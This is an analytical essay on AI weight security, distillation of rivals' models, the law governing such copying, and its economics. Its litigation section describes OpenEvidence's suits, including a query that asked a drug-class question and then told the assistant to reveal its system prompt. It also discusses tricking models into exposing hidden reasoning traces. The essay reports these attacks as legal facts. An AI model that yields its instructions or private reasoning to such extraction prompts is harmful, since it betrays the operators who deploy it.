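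Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer met that standard either. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous sources, because Anthropic knows its own systems and had little reason to understate their security.

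Earlier estimates were similar. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5 security, estimated that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3 (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, put them at roughly level 3. Because these judgements come from different people, we can't use them to measure exactly how much security improved, but nothing in them suggests that it kept pace with the models' growing value to a thief.

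The labs have adopted some measures from higher levels. For example, Anthropic limits outgoing data, but it does so through its network, while level 4 calls for limits in the hardware. An intruder who takes control of the network's software might be able to lift Anthropic's limit.

Level 5 is much further away. Ladish guessed that reaching it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research might take five years. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on US government rules for classified facilities, including rules on equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. Thiergart warns that the usual government methods may not suit AI companies, because security clearances take too long, many researchers are not US citizens, and strict limits on who may know what would slow the work.

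### Does soft theft make guarding the weights pointless?

Protecting a model's weights at great expense may seem futile if rivals can soon match the model by legal or semi-legal means. Banerjee makes a limited version of this argument, writing that a leading model's weights are not worth that much more to a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

This is partly right for models that are already on sale. If an equally good open-weight model appears six months after a closed one, a thief who steals the closed model on its release day gains at most a six-month advantage, which shrinks as open models catch up. But a thief who takes the model three months before its release gains nine months. During those first three months, the model may also be most useful for AI research, and the company may not have finished its safeguards.

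Weight theft also opens the model to people who couldn't distil it. A distiller needs a strong student model, a training team and a lot of computing power. A criminal group with none of these could run stolen weights on rented servers. Ladish worries that anyone willing to steal a powerful model is unlikely to be careful with it.

Thiergart gives another reason to protect the weights even if China catches up. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to sabotage it, or corrupt the data used to train the next one. Evenly matched rivals have more reason to sabotage each other, because a few weeks' delay could decide who leads. Soft theft doesn't reduce this danger.

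### What strong weight security leaves open

A lab could reach level 5 and still lose much of its advantage to competitors, because distillers need only the answers the lab sells. If the weights became much harder to steal, state-backed groups might put more effort into distillation and recruitment.

Training methods are harder to protect than weights or answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that they can't be isolated in a single file, and that someone can pick up a valuable idea just by seeing a colleague's screen. RAND identified 44 ways to obtain such insights and proposed a separate set of five security levels for protecting them.

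Very strong weight security could stop distillation if it prevented a company from offering its model to customers. Thiergart regards it as an open question whether a company can keep running a model for customers at level 5. If it can't, paying customers would lose access along with distillers.

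## Where the law draws the line

Stealing a model's weights is a crime, but a lab that objects to distillation has to rely on laws written for books, inventions, business secrets and hacking. *License to Distill*, an analysis by Variant, a venture-capital firm that wants smaller companies to be able to distil, separates getting a rival's answers from training on them. Labs have much stronger legal claims over the first than over the second.

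Courts have decided very little about copying a rival's model without taking its weights. As of May 2026, there was no known published decision directly on point, according to Mondaq, and none of the leading labs appears to have sued a rival over distillation in 2026. No prosecution for it appears to be public either, although US prosecutors can keep charges sealed until an arrest. The closest precedents concern websites, databases and a medical chatbot.

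### Copyright

To win a copyright case, a company must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the protected work. A distiller copies only the model's answers, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. The US Copyright Office won't register text that a machine generates from a prompt alone. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, and the machine determines the rhymes and the words in each line.

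If anyone owns such an answer, it is more likely to be the customer than the lab. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer. Anthropic does so only for customers who comply with its terms, so it might keep the rights to a distiller's output, but those rights probably don't exist.

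A lab could argue instead that the answers derive from the weights, as a film derives from a novel. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects the weights either, because an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person chose individually. The cost of training doesn't change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

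The best counterargument is that people design and train the model. The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued in 2019 that the person who programs and trains a machine is often involved enough in its output to count as an author. Their argument applies better to a program built to draw one kind of picture than to a general model, whose developers cannot foresee most of the questions it will answer.

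In September 2026 a federal appeals court gave the labs a more useful precedent. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points of law in court decisions. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing search engine, and its contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. She also rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

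ROSS did something close to distillation, since it trained a competing product on a rival's work. But human editors, not a model, wrote the headnotes it used. The ruling could help a lab defeat a distiller's fair-use defence, but the distiller needs that defence only if the lab has a copyright in its model's outputs. The court also noted that ROSS's system was not generative. It only returned passages from existing court decisions.

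A lab that argued for a narrow view of fair use would also weaken its own position. When authors sued Anthropic for training on their books, Anthropic argued that the training itself was fair use, and the court agreed. Anthropic then paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies. A copyright claim over a model's answers would therefore probably fail, and a lab fighting authors in court has good reason not to bring one.

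### Patents

To prove infringement, a patent owner must show that the defendant carried out every element of at least one patent claim, the formal definition of what the patent covers. A lab may hold patents on how its model works, but those methods run on the lab's own servers. The copier receives text, and receiving it does not mean using the patented methods. Sokhansanj notes that the leading labs have not alleged patent infringement.

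Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the US law firm Fenwick are more hopeful. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, they suggest that a lab could patent the copying process itself. One claim would cover using a new kind of teacher model, generating outputs from it and training a student on them. A second could cover any student this process produces. To prove infringement, the lab could put a watermark in the teacher's answers that remains detectable in the student. They cite a study in which about four in five patent suits between competitors that reached an infringement verdict ended in a permanent injunction. An injunction could stop a rival from using the student at all.

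Hinton and his colleagues published the general method of distillation in 2015, so a patent would have to claim something new about the teacher. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases held that applying standard machine-learning steps in a new field is an abstract idea that nobody can patent. The law firm Steptoe warns that the more detailed claims needed to avoid this problem could expose methods the lab wants to keep secret.

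The claim to the student model is difficult because courts judge whether such a product is new by the product itself, not by how it was made, and a distilled model may look much like any other. A US patent on the process alone would not reach training in China. Importing a product made by a patented process can infringe, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the same appeals court limited that rule to physical goods. Patents also typically take two years or more to obtain, by which time the teacher may be obsolete. A carefully written patent might one day work against an American competitor, but it is unlikely to help with the campaigns reported so far.

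### Trade secrets

A company must prove that it had a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it wrongfully. The federal statute's list of "improper means" includes theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but expressly excludes reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. A company can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, and a distiller can argue that it is doing the same with answers it has paid for.

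The labs' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife ran a database of life-insurance prices and let anyone look up a quote online. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the collection could be a trade secret even though each quote was public. It also held that it might be improper to use a bot to take more than any human could, just as aerial photography might be improper if a secret is visible only from above. After a second trial, the appeals court upheld the result in 2024.

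Distillation campaigns also send requests far faster than a person could. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months average about 19 a second. But Compulife had offered its website to people, whereas labs sell API access for software to use, so high volume is weaker evidence of wrongdoing by an API customer than it was in Compulife's case. False accounts are stronger evidence than volume because they involve misrepresentation.

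Identifying the secret is harder. Compulife's quotes were pieces of an existing database, so someone who collected enough of them had much of it. A distiller who collects millions of answers still doesn't have the weights, the training data or the recipe. A lab would have to argue that the answers together reveal what the model has learned, and Variant notes that no court has accepted this argument.

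Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for trade-secret protection than ordinary answers. Sokhansanj considers a claim over ordinary answers very unlikely to succeed, but accepts that the case would be different if distillers could get full private reasoning traces. In July 2026 he saw no evidence of this, though OpenAI has described operators who tried to get them that summer. A lab that hides its traces has taken steps to keep them secret, and someone who tricks the model into revealing them is doing more than reading what the lab sells. A trade-secret suit over distillation would probably be strongest if it were based on this kind of conduct.

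Trade-secret law can also reach someone who receives a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that another person obtained it improperly. A Mondaq article raises the question of whether this could cover a start-up that unknowingly builds on an open-weight model distilled from a closed one. After the public accusations against Moonshot, a company that downloads Kimi would find it harder to claim it had no reason for suspicion. But the closed model's developer would still have to show that a secret had passed into Kimi and remained secret after Moonshot published the weights.

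### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI assistant for doctors, came closest to getting a ruling on these questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get access, then sending dozens of prompts designed to make the assistant reveal how it worked. OpenEvidence was most concerned about its system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell a model how to behave.

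According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that prompting a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says that whatever a system reveals to a user with legitimate credentials may be too easy to discover to count as a trade secret, but that a court could still find the prompting technique improper. If Pathway did impersonate a doctor, it would have had a harder time arguing that its access was legitimate.

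OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, before the court had to decide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains that it did so because another competitor, Doximity, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a suit it had already brought against Doximity. The Pathway suit is probably the jailbreaking case that Sokhansanj mentions without naming, although he describes it as settled.

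In the Doximity case, the defendants admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be sent to OpenEvidence. One query asked whether an antibiotic belonged to a particular class and then told the assistant to give its prompt. The defendants argued that the system prompt could not be secret if anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a later motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the companies settled in October 2026.

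A third suit was about distillation itself. OpenEvidence accused Veracity-Health of asking OpenEvidence's model more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a close imitation of it. The suit alleged breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not trade-secret theft. The two companies told the court in October 2025 that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

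These cases suggest that OpenEvidence's lawyers had more confidence in its terms of use than in a trade-secret claim. They do not show that a trade-secret claim would fail, because plaintiffs drop claims for many reasons.

### Contract

A lab that sues for breach of contract must prove that the copier agreed to its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. Courts routinely enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models, sharing credentials or reselling access without approval, so most extraction campaigns break several of these rules.

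Loss is harder to prove, because a copier that pays $480,000 for 32 billion tokens looks like a good customer. The lab's real complaint is that the student model will take business from it, but to recover those profits, the lab would have to show which customers left and why. Hulse and his colleagues consider it unsettled whether a court would award lost profits or forbid the copier to use the student model. If the copier paid with stolen cards, the lab could at least claim the unpaid bill.

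The lab also has to find the right defendant. A contract binds only the parties to it, and a Chinese lab that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted the American lab's terms. The American lab could sue the reseller, but to hold the Chinese lab liable it would probably have to show that the two had acted together. Even if it won, Chinese courts might not enforce the judgment. Enforcing a judgment is less of a problem against a company with assets in the United States, such as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York.

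#### Does copyright law override the terms?

Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Contract claims come under state law, so a distiller can argue that a contract's ban on training is really a ban on copying text, which only copyright law can impose. The lack of copyright in AI answers does not defeat this argument, because text is still the kind of material that copyright law covers. A court may therefore conclude that Congress meant unprotected text to be free for anyone to copy.

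This argument succeeded in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms prohibited. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit. He reasoned that X did not own its users' posts but was using standard terms to claim an owner's power over them, thereby creating a "private copyright system". X also claimed that Bright Data had strained its servers, but gave too little detail. The companies settled before an appeals court could review the decision.

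AI labs are in a similar position, because they disclaim ownership of their models' answers and then restrict what customers may do with them. Henderson and Lemley think terms that restrict competition are even less likely to be enforceable than terms against harmful uses. A distiller could also argue that such terms violate antitrust law, but it would have to show harm to competition as a whole, which is difficult when several labs sell similar models.

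The labs have good replies. X's posts were open to the public, while a lab sends its API answers only to the customer who pays for them. Alsup also said that negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies do not raise the same concern. Variant cites legal scholar Guy Rub's 2017 review of four decades of cases as showing that courts usually let contract claims survive the main preemption test. A claim survives if it requires proof of something beyond copying, such as a broken promise.

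A ruling against Anthropic has helped to create a precedent on this point. Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, and Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims that belonged in federal court. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court. Anthropic could cite that ruling in a suit against a distiller, but the distiller could quote Anthropic's arguments in reply. The ruling also settled only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has raised preemption again in the state court.

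A lab that could prove a loss would probably win a contract claim against a direct, paying customer that had opened false accounts. It would be noticeably less likely to win against an honest customer whose only breach was training a competing model.

### Computer misuse and fraud

The CFAA, the main federal law against hacking, makes it unlawful to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who opened an account honestly does not commit a computer crime by training a rival model on the answers they receive.

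False credentials can change the result. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another federal appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to get protected records. Anyone could visit the site, but its login page was a barrier they had no right to pass.

A ban makes the case against a distiller clearer. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the company did so without authorisation. Before a ban, a distiller can say that the lab gave it an account and it only broke the rules. A distiller that comes back under a false name after a ban knows that the lab has refused it access.

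This reasoning applies well to networks that replace banned accounts with new ones, but the lab that issued the ban has to connect the new accounts to the person it banned. A Chinese lab may say that the reseller opened the accounts and that nobody banned the Chinese lab. It may still have had fair warning, because Anthropic does not sell access in China. But no court seems to have decided whether lying about one's location to open a first account violates the CFAA.

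In a civil case, the company also has to prove at least $5,000 in loss, and courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating the intrusion and improving defences, which would easily exceed $5,000 for a large campaign. Others require harm to the computers themselves, and distillation doesn't usually damage a server. Prosecutors can bring some CFAA charges without proving any loss, so a criminal case might avoid this problem.

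Prosecutors could also charge fraud, most easily where an account network used stolen credit cards or login credentials. Wire fraud might also cover false accounts that the copier pays for with its own money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who obtains money or property by lying can be guilty even if the victim suffers no net financial loss. A defendant would argue that access to a chatbot is not property, which is an open question.

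A CFAA or fraud case over false accounts would therefore have a good chance in an American court. But the people responsible would first have to appear there, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

### The European Union and China

Contract terms may be more secure in the EU than in the United States. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database protected by neither copyright nor the special EU database right could still restrict its use by contract. The database right probably doesn't help a lab, because it covers investment in collecting existing material, and a model creates its answers on request. EU trade-secret law allows people to study and test publicly available products. They may also test products they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. The EU's AI Act might make secrecy harder, since developers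 must document how they train and test their models and give regulators the documents on request. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on copying a model through its answers.

Chinese law may suit the labs' complaint better than American law. Since October 2025, China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has prohibited businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts fair competition. That seems to cover the use of false accounts, although a court would have to accept that a model's answers are data its developer "holds". Chinese courts have already protected a model under this law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video app Douyin against the company behind the camera app B612, whose cartoon filter used a model with nearly the same structure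 and parameters as Douyin's. The court treated this as unfair competition without needing to find a copyright in the model. But the evidence pointed to copied weights, so the case resembles weight theft more than distillation. An American lab could sue a Chinese distiller in China, but Chinese officials have publicly defended distillation as a common technique, which might discourage a lab from trying.

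### Verdicts on the five test cases

These verdicts are for US law.

| Case | Likely verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Millions of answers through false accounts | Getting the answers was unlawful | High, especially after a ban |
| | Training on them was not unlawful in itself, apart from any breach of contract | Moderate |
| 2. An honest account used for grading | No crime | High |
| | A breach of contract that a court would enforce | Low to moderate |
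| 3. A researcher who rebuilds a method from memory | Lawful if the method is general skill, unlawful if it is a specific trade secret | High on the rule, low on how a court would classify a given method |
| 4. Training on an open-weight model under its licence | Lawful | Very high |
| 5. An employee who downloads the weights | Trade-secret theft | Very high |

In case 1, the second verdict could change if the copier tricked the model into revealing its hidden reasoning, because training on those private traces might count as using a stolen trade secret. Confidence in the first verdict depends on the copier's use of false accounts. If a lab had collected the same answers through honest accounts, only the contract claim would remain.

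In case 2, the start-up might say it used the scores only to check its model's quality. Checking and training can produce very similar requests, so the rival would probably need the start-up's internal records to show that the scores served as a reward in RL. The rival would then face the same arguments about loss and preemption as in any other contract case.

The new employer in case 3 has more protection than the researcher, as the dismissal of xAI's suit against OpenAI shows.

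Even case 4 has limits, because open-weight licences have conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to models to make a separate agreement once its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes $20 million over 12 months. Henderson and Lemley point out that such licences normally depend on copyright in the licensed material, so if weights have no copyright, Moonshot might have trouble enforcing this one against someone who never agreed to it. The other risk is that the open model contains another lab's trade secrets, though no court has yet found that distillation can transfer them.

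The CFAA may not apply to case 5. If the employee's job included access to the weights, *Van Buren* suggests that downloading them for a bad purpose was not unauthorised access. Prosecutors would rely on trade-secret law instead, as they did against Linwei Ding.

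## Whether copying a rival's capabilities is unfair or harmful

Under current US law, a company that trains its model on a rival's answers may have done nothing worse than break a contract. People who want stricter rules usually argue that copying is unfair to the developer who paid for the original, or that it gives dangerous capabilities to people who should not have them.

### The free-riding argument

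Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats Chinese labs as free riders, who enjoy a benefit that somebody else paid for. American labs spend billions of dollars on computing and try to earn the money back from subscriptions and API fees, which works only if customers can't easily get the same capabilities elsewhere. On this view, Chinese labs that extract those capabilities and release the results for free subsidise AI users everywhere at the American labs' expense.

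The full argument has five steps:

1. A leading model costs a great deal to develop.
2. Copying it costs far less.
3. A copy shortens the time in which the developer can earn its money back.
4. Developers and investors therefore spend less on new models.
5. Governments or courts should therefore restrict copying.

Suppose a model costs $1,000 million to develop and sells for twelve months before it is obsolete. It earns $150 million a month while it has no equal and $50 million a month once a copy is on sale. (Both figures are what remains after the developer has paid for the computing that answers customers.) If the copy appears after t months, the developer's profit in millions of dollars is:

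150t + 50(12 − t) − 1,000 = 100t − 400

| When the copy appears | Income before the copy | Income after the copy | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,800 million | None | $800 million profit |
| Month six | $900 million | $300 million | $200 million profit |
| Month four | $600 million | $400 million | Breaks even |
| Month three | $450 million | $450 million | $100 million loss |

A developer that expected a copy by month three would not build the model.

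The result depends heavily on how much the developer still earns after the copy appears. If it still earned $100 million a month instead of $50 million, it would make a $200 million profit for the year even if the copy appeared on the first day. Anything above about $83 million a month would cover the development cost within the year.

The loss from copying also depends on the model's commercial life. If the developer replaced the model after eight months, a copy at month six would cost it only two months of income, or $200 million instead of $600 million, but the developer would then only break even.

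Estimates of the harm from copying also need to account for other labs, which often catch up on their own. In this example, the developer loses $100 million for each month that a rival arrives earlier. If an independent competitor would have appeared at month seven, a copier who arrives at month six has done $100 million of damage. Assuming that no other rival would have appeared would overstate the damage as $600 million.

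### How much cheaper copying is

Leading models are expensive to develop, and Anthropic says distillation lets companies mimic their capabilities for "a fraction of the development time and cost". The answers used for distillation do cost much less than developing a leading model, since 32 billion tokens might cost $480,000. But the copier still has to pretrain a model and run RL on it.

Economists have found that imitation often costs more than people assume. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI models, and the ratio could be much lower. But a copier that spent $650 million to match a $1 billion model would not be free-riding much on its rival's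 investment.

Chinese labs appear to spend far less than American ones, but this gap doesn't show how much distillation saved, because other factors may also lower their costs. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American competitors. He offers several possible reasons, including lower pay and that catching up is cheaper than going first. Moonshot also credits new designs and better training methods with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

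### How much income a copy takes away

Anthropic's results for July to September 2026 provide a rough test, because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Lambert called it the strongest open model ever released. By then, companies had begun to move from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

In the worked example, the developer loses two thirds of its monthly income when the copy appears. Anthropic's revenue instead rose to $16.95 billion, 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its growth did slow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic also went from a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss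 on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links that loss to the cost of extra computing. This suggests that a shortage of computing power limited Anthropic more than a shortage of customers did.

This is good evidence that a strong, cheap rival does not immediately ruin a leading lab. But it can't show how much more Anthropic would have earned without Kimi K3, and Kimi K3 ranked below the best American models on most overall measures.

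Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects the leading labs to be fine. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, he argues that downloading a model saves the cost of developing it but not the cost of running it. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Thompson notes that Kimi reportedly uses significantly more tokens per task, and if it used twice as many, the customer would save nothing on output. He thinks the American labs can charge high prices because computing is scarce, and could cut them later and still profit from their scale, customer data and popular coding tools.

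The blog post *Distilling The Moat* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It predicts that even with defences against distillation, closed models will at best keep a shrinking lead, too small to justify their much higher cost. The 2026 revenue figures so far are more consistent with Thompson's view. But if his explanation is right, they come from a period when computing power was scarce, and copies may take more business from the leading labs once the shortage ends.

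### Whether investment falls

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and other long-lived equipment. According to cloudmagazin (2026), Ball accepts that open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do, but thinks they slow the development of better models. Investors have little reason to pay for the next training run if a free competitor soon matches the result. Ball works for a company that sells closed models, but Lambert, who builds open ones, agrees with him about the economics. Lower margins leave the labs less to reinvest, and investors who expect lower profits will pay less for the labs' shares.

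However, Ball's argument applies to any strong free model, including one whose developer never used a rival's answers. It supports restricting distillation only to the extent that distillation improved the free model or led to its earlier release.

Investment also remains enormous. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of that. In November, more than eight months after it first accused the three Chinese labs, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in computing commitments. Some of that computing will serve customers instead of training models, and Anthropic might have committed even more if nobody had copied it. But the figures rule out the simple prediction that copying would make investors give up.

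One possible reason is that a leading model is worth more to its developer than the revenue from its sales. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A lab with that plan would have reason to build the model in the worked example even if it expected a rival to copy it at month three. The model could help the lab build the next one, and the $100 million loss would then be part of the next model's cost.

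Research on other industries is also mixed on whether imitation reduces investment. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed American manufacturers in 1994 and found that most relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents. James Bessen and Eric Maskin showed in a 2009 theoretical paper that imitation can even increase innovation when each invention builds on earlier ones, because imitators may invent something the original firm can use. AI research fits that description fairly well. But the original firm benefits only if it can learn from its imitators, which it can't do if they keep their improvements secret. Moonshot publishes many of its methods, so American labs can learn from it.

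Competition can also be too weak or too strong to encourage innovation. Philippe Aghion and his colleagues found in 2005, using data on British companies, that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Nobody knows whether the AI industry has passed that point. There is little sign that it has, since several labs now release new models every few months, but this could change if prices fell sharply.

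### Whether restricting copying would help

Even if copying reduces investment, governments should restrict it only if the extra models that developers would build as a result are worth more than the benefits of copying. In the example, some of the $100 million a month that the developer loses becomes the copier's income, and some stays with customers, who now pay less.

Restrictions can also hold back later research. In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared human genes in the public domain with genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and protected by contract. She estimated that Celera's restrictions, which lasted two years at most, reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. Like the AI labs, Celera sold access to information under terms that limited what customers could do with it.

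Sokhansanj adds that the leading labs have themselves used open-source software and published research, and that they improve their models with data from their users. In his view, the labs should not be free to learn from everyone else while holding broad new rights to stop others from learning from them.

The free-riding argument therefore shows that copying could sometimes do harm, but the evidence from 2026 does not support a broad ban. The case for a ban would be much stronger if a lab cancelled a model because it expected a rival to copy it.

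### The consistency objection

Many people ridiculed the accusations of February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside its settlement with authors, which paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. According to Just Security, Elon Musk wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

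On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk admitted that his own company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The admission came in *Musk v. Altman*, his suit over OpenAI, which he had helped found as a nonprofit and claimed had been stolen from him. When OpenAI's lawyers first asked, he replied that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", so they had to ask again. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) described the admission as perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then.

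It is strong evidence about xAI, because Musk had nothing to gain from it. xAI may also have gone well beyond occasional use. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which cites reporting by The Information, xAI trained a coding model on Claude's answers for months. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access in January, xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. If so, an American lab also got around a ban to keep distilling Claude.

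The charge of inconsistency against Anthropic and OpenAI rests mainly on how they collected books, websites and other material, and none of this shows that either company distilled a competitor. To answer the charge, the labs need a principle that permits their own training and forbids their rivals'. But the charge doesn't show that distillation is harmless, because a company that has wronged authors can still be wronged by someone else.

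*Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a lawsuit with music publishers, compared Claude's learning to a person reading a work and absorbing its themes. Anthropic's February statement on distillation, quoted by Interconnects, called the technique "widely used and legitimate" but objected to competitors using it to acquire capabilities cheaply and quickly. Together these suggest a distinction between a model that turns its sources into something new and a student model that competes directly with its teacher. The distinction is reasonable, but many authors would reply that AI-written text also competes with their work.

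How the copier gets access is a better basis for a consistent rule. The judge in the authors' case treated the training separately from the pirated copies (Goldman, 2025, *A federal judge says training AI on copyrighted works is ‘fair use’*). If the same reasoning applied to distillation, training on Claude's answers would be acceptable, but collecting them through false accounts would not. Anthropic could then condemn the February campaigns without contradicting itself, but it would have more trouble defending its terms of service, which also bind honest, paying customers.

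### Thompson's proposal

Thompson takes the objection further and asks of distillation, "Who is exactly being wronged here?" He argues that the labs distilled their own models from what other people put on the internet. In July 2026 he proposed a US law stating explicitly that collecting data to train models is fair use, which would protect the labs from copyright suits. The law would also bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies, giving other companies the right to learn from the labs' models.

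His practical reason is that American developers of open models, such as Thinking Machines, can currently learn from Claude or GPT only indirectly, through Chinese models. He would rather let them do so directly. The programmer Simon Willison, who called the proposal interesting, thought it would also address the labs' hypocrisy (Willison (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*).

The proposal treats the labs and their competitors alike, but authors and musicians would lose their claims and get nothing in return. It might also achieve less than Thompson hopes, because a lab that could no longer forbid distillation could still hide its models' reasoning traces or raise its prices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied to him publicly.

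Lambert likes the conclusion but rejects one of the reasons for it. Thompson believes distillation has become more valuable as RL has grown more important, because a copier can use a rival's model as a teacher. *Open models recap*, by Lambert and Brand, discusses why this may be wrong. A large RL run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and Lambert thinks having Claude or GPT grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow, and might work no better than a grader the lab built itself.

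Cost alone may not be decisive. Sending 30 million attempts of 50,000 tokens each to GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 per million input tokens, would cost $7.5 million plus the price of the replies, which a large lab could afford. Lambert's doubts about speed and quality are more persuasive. If he is right, Thompson's law would help American open models less than Thompson expects, and distillation would harm the leading labs less than they fear.

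### The benefits of competition

Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation can help prevent a few companies with vast computing power and stores of user data from dominating AI. He notes that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Customers benefit from lower prices and can adapt an open model to their own work.

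Lambert accepts that open models will reduce the leading labs' profits and slow progress towards the most powerful AI, but he thinks this is good for society. It gives people more time to solve the problems that new capabilities create, and it prevents any one company from having too much control over those capabilities. So even if copying reduces investment, people who worry about the speed of AI development might not consider that a harm.

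However, these benefits come mainly from cheap and open models. A lab that copies a rival and keeps the result to itself adds a competitor but gives researchers nothing to study or adapt. The benefits also don't depend on false accounts, except where a developer could not have built a good open model without using such accounts.

### Who owns a capability and who gains it

The security argument is about who ends up with a capability, regardless of who owns it. Just Security bases its case for government action on this argument, which it says holds even if American labs have copied too. Its concern is that capabilities from American models will reach China's military and intelligence services, in models that may lack the original safeguards.

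The two arguments can give different answers about the same technique:

| What happens | Is it unfair to the developer? | Is it a security concern? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese lab distils a dangerous skill through false accounts | Yes | Yes |
| The same lab pays the developer for permission | No | Yes |
| The same lab develops the skill independently | No | Yes |
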